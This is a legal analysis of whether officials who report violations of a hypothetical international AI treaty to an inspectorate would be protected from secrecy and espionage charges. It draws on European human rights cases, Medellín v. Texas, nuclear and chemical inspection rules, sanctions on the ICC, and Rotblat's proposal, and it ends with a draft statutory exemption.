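The judges in Strasbourg found that Romania had no proper procedure for such reports and that the committee was not an effective alternative. They thought the public interest in knowing about illegal surveillance was especially strong in a country that had lived under a communist secret police, and that it outweighed the damage to confidence in the service. They also criticised the Romanian courts for refusing to examine whether the secrecy was justified. The ruling came almost seventeen years after the press conference. In 2016 the Council of Europe's governments were still asking Romania to change its laws, according to the European Implementation Network's *Government surveillance in Romania*.

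Grigory Pasko lost his case at the European Court of Human Rights in October 2009, just over three years before Bucur won. Pasko was a Russian naval officer who wrote for the Pacific Fleet's newspaper and also worked with Japanese media. His footage of the navy dumping radioactive waste in the Sea of Japan caused an outcry when the Japanese broadcaster NHK showed it, according to Newswatch's *European court rejects complaint by Russian environmental journalist* (2009). But the Russian courts had convicted him over his notes from the commanders' meeting, which they said he meant to give to a foreigner.

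In *Case of Pasko v. Russia* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of Article 10, by six votes to one. It treated Pasko as a serving officer with a duty of discretion, not as a journalist. The notes described naval exercises and units, and experts had testified that disclosing them could damage national security. The judges thought the Russian courts had examined his arguments carefully, and noted that his four-year sentence was far below the statutory minimum. Voorhoof (2010), in *European Court of Human Rights*, calls the case highly controversial, with good reason, since the navy had an obvious motive to punish Pasko for the film.

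The recipient's nationality only partly explains the different results. Bucur's recordings showed the wrongdoing itself, whereas Pasko's notes, as the courts described them, were ordinary military secrets that proved nothing about waste. An engineer should therefore send the inspectorate evidence of the training run and leave out details of how soldiers guard the site. *Pasko* is still an unfavourable precedent for variant A, because a government would surely stress the official's duty of discretion and the foreigners on the inspectorate's staff.

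### Inspectorate or newspaper?

Suppose the engineer is British and a court applies the six criteria. The choice of recipient affects nearly all of them.

| Criterion | Newspaper | Inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Last resort | External but confidential, so easier to justify |
| Authenticity | Reporters may be unable to check technical logs | Inspectors can check before anyone acts |
| Good faith | Strong if unpaid | Strong if unpaid, weaker if the engineer hoped to help a rival state |
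| Public interest | Informs voters directly | Gets the treaty enforced, but voters may never hear of it |
| Harm | Hostile intelligence services read it too | Smaller if inspectors withhold technical details from member states |
| Punishment | Probably the two-year leak offence | Possibly life, if a court finds a foreign link |

Disclosure to the inspectorate does better on channel and harm, the criteria that usually decide secrecy cases. The engineer would still have to explain why they did not tell a superior or Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. They could draw a good answer from *Bucur* if ministers approved the violation, but a poor one if a single agency hid it from them.

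The democratic case for disclosure to the press is that Article 10 protects debate, and a government that settles the matter quietly with inspectors may never have to answer to its own voters. A private letter to a treaty body also seems to be the kind of expression the whistleblower cases cover. A court might doubt this, but the Court has applied the same criteria to confidential complaints. In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), a doctor had reported a colleague to the prosecutor on suspicion of killing patients. He lost for failing to check the allegation properly, rather than for reporting it privately. The engineer could lose for the same reason if the logs show a run that the inspectorate had secretly approved.

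The engineer could lose this protection by accepting payment. In *Norman v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a prison officer who had sold information to a journalist did not count as a whistleblower, because the public interest was not his only concern. Motive would not matter under the Tshwane Principles, but the kind of reward Scher proposes would give a British prosecutor an argument both in the domestic courts and at the European Court of Human Rights. A treaty could reduce the problem by limiting payments to legal costs and lost income.

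In variant B, the employee has a good chance because the logs reveal little beyond the violation, and *Halet* protects people who breach a private employer's confidence. Variant C is the easiest to defend because the disclosure is only one sentence and an address. The outcome in variant A depends on what else is in the memorandum.

Even a strong case under Article 10 might not keep the engineer out of prison. British judges must take Strasbourg's rulings into account, but the House of Lords decided *Shayler* six years before *Guja*, and lower courts would have to follow *Shayler* until the Supreme Court departed from it. Halet won almost seven years after his first conviction, and a sentence for leaking would be over long before then.

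## When a treaty makes the report lawful

A defence or an appeal to Strasbourg helps the engineer only after an arrest. A treaty could make the report legal before the engineer sends it, if three conditions hold. The treaty must let the inspectorate accept information from individuals. It must have force in the engineer's own courts as well as between governments. And a statute or an official must permit the engineer to pass on the secret. Existing inspection treaties for nuclear and chemical weapons do not seem to meet all three conditions in any country.

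### What nuclear and chemical inspectors may receive

After inspectors found Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA began to look further beyond what states declare. It made more use of satellite images from member governments, and it now also evaluates open sources and material from third parties, which could include a letter from an engineer. But its agreements bind only the state and the agency, and its power to evaluate such a letter does not give anyone the right to send it.

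The secrecy rules in those agreements mostly protect the inspected state. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and a state can insist that inspectors study sensitive designs on its own premises. The Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, lets a state restrict what they see to protect commercial secrets and knowledge useful for making weapons. A prosecutor could argue that the agency agreed to learn sensitive facts only in these ways.

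The Chemical Weapons Convention is more explicit about how inspectors interview a facility's staff. A representative of the inspected state sits in and can object to questions that seem irrelevant, so an employee who wants to reveal a violation would have to do so in front of the government hiding it. Only member states can request a challenge inspection. An informant who writes to the secretariat in The Hague may therefore need a foreign government to take up the case, and dealing with that government directly would increase the risk of an espionage charge. An AI treaty could avoid this by letting the inspectorate open an investigation based on a tip.

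### The American security exclusion

The United States signed its Additional Protocol on 12 June 1998. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it did not have to accept inspections, and it kept the right to exclude places and activities of "direct national security significance", according to the findings in *22 USC 8101*. When Congress passed the implementing statute, it recorded that the country would neither allow inspections of such places nor declare anything about them (US Code (2006)).

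The US Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities* also requires American officials to accompany the inspectors at all times. Nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism may not take part in inspections. Nothing in the Act permits anyone to disclose Restricted Data or other classified information to the agency or its employees (US Code).

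That last provision removes a possible defence but creates no new crime. Without it, a defendant charged under section 793 could have argued that Congress made IAEA inspectors entitled recipients when it let them into the country.

The exclusion makes sense for nuclear inspections because the treaty does not forbid the United States to have nuclear weapons, so there is no breach to hide. But if an AI treaty limited America's own training runs and Congress copied the exclusion into the implementing statute, any project the armed forces ran could escape inspection, and an official who reported one would be no better off than today.

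The 1998 statute that implements the chemical weapons treaty has a similar exception, which lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such right. The statute does not appear to give employees any right to inform the inspectors.

### Medellín v. Texas

Even if an AI treaty obliged every party to protect people who report violations, the engineer could not rely on that clause in court in dualist countries until the legislature had enacted it. This is only partly true of the United States, where courts apply some treaties directly.

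The leading decision concerns José Medellín, a Mexican citizen whom Texas had sentenced to death for murder. A treaty required the police to tell him that he could contact his consulate, but they had not done so. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled in the *Avena* case that the United States had to reconsider the convictions of Medellín and about fifty other Mexicans. President George W. Bush then told state courts in a memorandum to comply.

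In 2008 the Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the memorandum bound Texas. According to the summary FindLaw reproduces, a treaty is domestic law only if Congress has passed a statute implementing it or if the treaty "itself conveys an intention that it be 'self-executing'" and the country ratified it on that basis. The United States had promised in the UN Charter to comply with the international court's rulings, but the majority read this as a commitment to act later through Congress and the President, not as an instruction to judges. For the same reason, a clause in which each party to an AI treaty "undertakes to protect" informants would probably not be domestic law without a statute.

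The dissenting judges objected that the majority was looking for words that treaties seldom contain. Countries have different rules on how treaties enter domestic law, so negotiators have little reason to settle the question in the text. That criticism is fair, but drafters who know about the decision can include the words. The Senate could still thwart them, as it often consents to a treaty on the condition that the treaty is not self-executing.

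Another part of the ruling would hurt the engineer more. The US Supreme Court (2008) wrote that the American government's interpretation of a treaty "is entitled to great weight". In the test case, the government interpreting the treaty is also breaking it, and its lawyers would presumably argue that the clause on informants gives nobody any rights.

Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, although the international ruling still bound the United States. The breach gave Mexico a diplomatic grievance but did not help him. An engineer could likewise go to prison while the inspectorate's other members correctly protested that the prosecution violated the treaty.

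### British and Dutch courts

British law is stricter, because a treaty creates no rights or duties in domestic law unless Parliament enacts it. The House of Lords held this in 1989, when it heard claims against the member states of the International Tin Council, an intergovernmental organisation that had run out of money. Ratification does not change the rule, even though Parliament now has a chance to object beforehand.

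Refugee law offers a close parallel to a clause protecting informants. The 1951 Refugee Convention forbids states to punish refugees for entering illegally, under certain conditions. Britain ratified it in 1954, but its prosecutors kept charging asylum seekers who had used false passports until the High Court criticised the practice in 1999. Parliament then created a statutory defence that was narrower than the treaty. In *Pepushi* (2004), the High Court ruled that judges must apply the statute where the two differ. An AI treaty would likewise protect an engineer only as far as Parliament had written that protection into an Act. The National Security Act's defence for conduct under an agreement needs no further legislation, but it does not cover the most serious charge.

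In the Netherlands the engineer would have a better chance. The Dutch constitution gives direct force to published treaty provisions that can bind everyone, and forbids courts to apply a statute that conflicts with them. In 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court used this rule to strike down an exemption that let people smoke in small cafés. It held that the clause of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention requiring protection from smoke in public places was precise enough for judges to apply.

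A treaty clause forbidding punishment of anyone who reports a breach to the inspectorate would probably pass the same test and defeat a Dutch secrecy charge, but a clause asking governments to "encourage" reporting would not. The wording matters even where the treaty is fully part of national law, since German judges in the 1920s convicted informants partly because no clause of the Versailles treaty limited the treason law.

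### Permission without a new statute

The President cannot turn a treaty into general law by memorandum. The Congressional Research Service's *Can the President Compel Domestic Enforcement of an International Tribunal's Judgment?* explains that *Medellín* also decided this point. But the President controls who may receive classified information, and could publish a standing order authorising officials to send the inspectorate evidence of treaty breaches. The inspectorate would then be entitled to receive the memorandum in variant A, and section 793 should not apply. American courts also hesitate to convict people who reasonably relied on an official assurance that their conduct was legal.

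Such an order would take far less time than a statute, but the engineer could not fully trust it. A later president could revoke it, and a president might depart from it in secret. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a Justice Department opinion that a president may depart from an executive order without issuing a new one. The order would also offer little protection under section 794, which lists foreign citizens among the forbidden recipients even if the executive has cleared them. A British order that let the inspectorate authorise disclosures would leave a similar gap for civil servants.

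### Iraqi scientists and Resolution 1441

In November 2002 the UN Security Council tried to give inspectors direct access to insiders. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441* required Iraq to provide "immediate, unimpeded, unrestricted, and private access" to anyone UNMOVIC or the IAEA wanted to interview. The inspectors could hold interviews anywhere they chose inside or outside Iraq, exclude Iraqi observers, and help interviewees leave the country with their families. As written, these terms were far stronger than the interview rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

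In practice few scientists would talk to inspectors alone. Hans Blix told the Council in late January 2003 that UNMOVIC had requested private interviews with about eleven people in Baghdad and that none had agreed without an Iraqi official present. By 7 March it had asked 38 people, and ten had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week. Blix said it was hard to rule out pressure on witnesses inside Iraq and that he would soon ask for interviews abroad. The inspectors left on 18 March, before any interviews abroad had taken place, and the American-led invasion began two days later.

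The resolution was binding on Iraq, but it contained no promise that scientists would escape punishment at home. Its ban on hostile acts protected UN staff and member states that were enforcing the Council's decisions. Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, said in January 2003 that Saddam Hussein had ordered the killing of scientists who cooperated, and of their families. Other American claims about Iraq from those months proved false, so this one deserves some caution, but scientists who had lived under Saddam had reason to be afraid even without a specific threat. The travel clause also offered less than it appeared to, because Blix disliked the idea of running a defection service and a scientist could take only a limited number of relatives.

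American investigators later found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles years before, so many of the scientists who refused had nothing to reveal. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how much insiders would disclose under better conditions, but stronger evidence that a right of access for inspectors does little for witnesses who remain subject to their own government's criminal law.

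### Penalties for helping the International Criminal Court

Some governments have instead penalised help to an international body. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Neither the United States nor Israel is a member, but the court claims jurisdiction over their citizens for crimes committed on a member's territory.

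In February 2025 President Trump signed an order that allows sanctions on the court's staff and those who support them. Americans may not provide "services" to a person under sanctions, and a wilful violation can bring up to twenty years in prison. Matthew Smith, an American who had been giving the court's prosecutors evidence of atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar, stopped because of the order. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine found that the order probably restricted more speech than the constitution allows, and blocked its enforcement against Smith and one other advocate, but no one else.

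In August 2026 Washington extended the sanctions to the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer (AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026)). On 9 October it sanctioned the whole court, citing the court's jurisdiction over Americans abroad (Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026)). *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) describes the announcement as a six-month ultimatum. Three of the court's judges were already suing to overturn the sanctions against them and the underlying order (MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*).

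*International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that the measures against the court itself are due to take effect on 7 April 2027 and will punish companies and individuals who provide it with services. The court's 125 member states met from 30 November to discuss how to delay or soften the measures. Diplomats expected the meeting to choose someone to lead talks with Washington, but not to agree on reforms that would satisfy the US.

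Sending evidence may not count as a service. The sanctions statute exempts "information or informational materials", which might cover existing documents. But the exemption excludes exports that the espionage chapter of the criminal code prohibits, so it would not help the official in variant A. An employee who wrote a new technical analysis at investigators' request could also fall outside it, because the Treasury has long treated material made to order as a service.

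A more direct bill in Israel, proposed by Likud member of parliament Amit Halevi, would ban cooperation with the court. It passed a preliminary vote by 25 to 10 in February 2025, according to The New Arab's *Israel seeks to jail anyone who cooperates with the ICC* (2025). Verfassungsblog's *Criminalizing Knowledge* (2025) reports that anyone who gave the court information without a political appointee's permission would face five years in prison, or life if the information was classified. It warns that security forces might classify evidence of war crimes just to increase the penalty. The bill also defines the court to include anyone who assists it, even on their own initiative, so giving evidence to a human rights group that helps the prosecutors could be a crime.

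Later in 2025, Dan Illouz, another member of parliament, introduced a second bill to limit cooperation with the court. Neither bill appears to have become law. Israel held an election on 27 October 2026, and the new parliament took office on 10 November without a new government (Scheer, 2026, *Israel's parliament sworn in as Eisenkot tries to forge a government*). The new parliament can resume bills that had passed a first reading, as the Israel Democracy Institute explains. Halevi's bill seems to have reached only the preliminary vote, in which case its supporters would have to start again.

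These measures, like the part of Russia's Article 284.3 on international organisations, concern a court that both countries refused to join. A state that had ratified an AI treaty would find it awkward to copy them. The engineer is in more danger if the state withdraws, because the government could then impose sanctions on the inspectorate. After that, even an uncleared employee with no state secrets might break the law by answering the inspectors' questions.

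### Rotblat's clause

Joseph Rotblat was a physicist who left the wartime atomic bomb project and later won the Nobel Peace Prize. His *Societal Verification* (1993) proposed that a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons should oblige every party to change its own law. Citizens would have both the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority, even where doing so had previously been treason.

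The idea was already more than thirty years old. In 1960 the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted a disarmament plan that required people to report violations to a UN inspection service and barred nations from penalising them for it. Informants and their families could get rewards and asylum. Lewis Bohn, an arms control researcher, wanted the treaty to require governments to pass and publicise laws against keeping a violation secret from the inspectors. Failing to do so would itself be a major violation.

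Bohn's version has the practical advantage that anyone can check whether a parliament has enacted the exemption, while inspectors may never find a hidden data centre. A state that refuses to enact it therefore reveals something about its intentions before there is a violation to report.

Rotblat accepted that people might not use the right. He cited a 1958 opinion poll in six countries in which clear majorities favoured a duty to report secret nuclear weapons work and at least half of the respondents said they would report it. Among scientists and engineers, 84% said they would, compared with 69% of other respondents. But respondents risked nothing by saying so, and the poll covered only democracies, so the figures are weak evidence of what an official who faces prison would do. Rotblat's better argument is that inspectors need only a few genuine reports to start an investigation.

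Rotblat also worried about hoaxes, which a cheating government might organise to discredit the system. He was doubtful about rewards because they might encourage false reports, and he suggested ignoring anonymous reports, checking who the informants were and punishing deliberate lies. Ignoring every anonymous report seems too strict for AI, because an address or a set of chip serial numbers can be checked no matter who sends it, and an engineer in a country without independent courts may have no other safe way to report.

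Rotblat was too optimistic in thinking that such laws might be easier to pass than people feared. He reasoned that they would only support a promise the government had already made. But the Chemical Weapons Convention, which states signed in the same year, contains no right to report, and neither does the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

The 2002 protocol to the UN torture convention, a human rights treaty, comes closer. It lets international experts visit prisons and interview people in private, and Article 15 forbids any official to punish someone for giving those experts information, "whether true or false". More than ninety states, including Britain and Germany, have joined the protocol and so accepted a clause of roughly this kind, though for prisons, where an inspector rarely learns much that an enemy could use.

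The Paris Call and the draft AI treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues both include a promise to protect informants. In Britain at least, the engineer could rely on the treaty's promise in court only after Parliament had enacted it.

### A statutory exemption, applied to variant A

A national law that did this might have a central sentence such as the following.

> A person commits no offence by giving the inspectorate's secretariat information that the person reasonably believes to show a breach of the treaty, or by copying, keeping or carrying information for that purpose.

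Each part of the exemption answers a problem that the official in variant A would meet under existing laws when sending the marked memorandum.

| Element | Problem it solves | Effect in variant A |
|---|---|---|
| Names the secretariat as a lawful recipient | Section 793 covers anyone "not entitled to receive" the information | The official may write to the secretariat, but not to a national delegation |
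| Covers all offences, including espionage and treason | Canada's defence applies to two sections, so prosecutors can choose another | Prosecutors cannot switch to section 794 |
| Requires only reasonable belief | German law can punish a person who is wrong | The official stays safe if the inspectorate had secretly approved the run |
| Covers preparation | Keeping or copying a document can be a crime in itself | An arrest on the way to the post office leads to no conviction |
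| Does not require an internal report first | A superior may be running the project | The official need not warn anyone |
| Makes prosecutors disprove the exemption | Canada puts the burden on the defendant | The official needs to produce only some evidence of the breach |
| Continues after withdrawal from the treaty | A government could give notice when it expects exposure | The official may still report a breach that took place before withdrawal |

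The memorandum may also contain information unrelated to the violation, such as the guards' shifts or the name of a source in a foreign ministry. A total exemption would let a spy attach anything to a genuine report. But few officials would dare to use an exemption that failed whenever one sentence was unnecessary.

A reasonable compromise would protect the pages on location and purpose in every case. The official would be liable for disclosing the other pages only if they knew that those pages did not help to prove the breach and could cause serious harm. Disclosing the guards' shifts might be protected under this test, since they suggest how important the building is, but disclosing the source's name would not be. The official should remove the page that names the source, and the secretariat should have to return or destroy any such material it receives.

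Governments would object that a foreign intelligence service might recruit an official to send secrets through the inspectorate. The exemption would not protect copies sent to a foreign service, and prosecutors could charge the official separately for those. It also would not protect an official who knew that the inspector was working for a foreign service. But the Iraqi inspections showed that a government can misuse an inspectorate without the inspectorate's leaders knowing, so parties would want strict rules on who may open officials' reports.

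A harder objection is that the exemption would work unevenly. American and British officials could expect a court to apply it, but Russian officials could not, judging by what happened to the list of facts that Russian law forbids the state to classify. Chinese officials would face judges who answer to the Communist Party. Countries with independent courts would therefore face more reports than their rivals, and their legislators might refuse to pass the exemption as a result. Asylum would offset part of the imbalance if the engineer could leave the country.

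The treaty could at least require each party to enact the exemption before its membership takes effect and to send the text to the inspectorate. Each party could then see what the others had promised their citizens. If a government later arrested someone for using the exemption, the other parties could treat the arrest as a breach of the treaty and ask for an inspection of whatever that person had tried to report.
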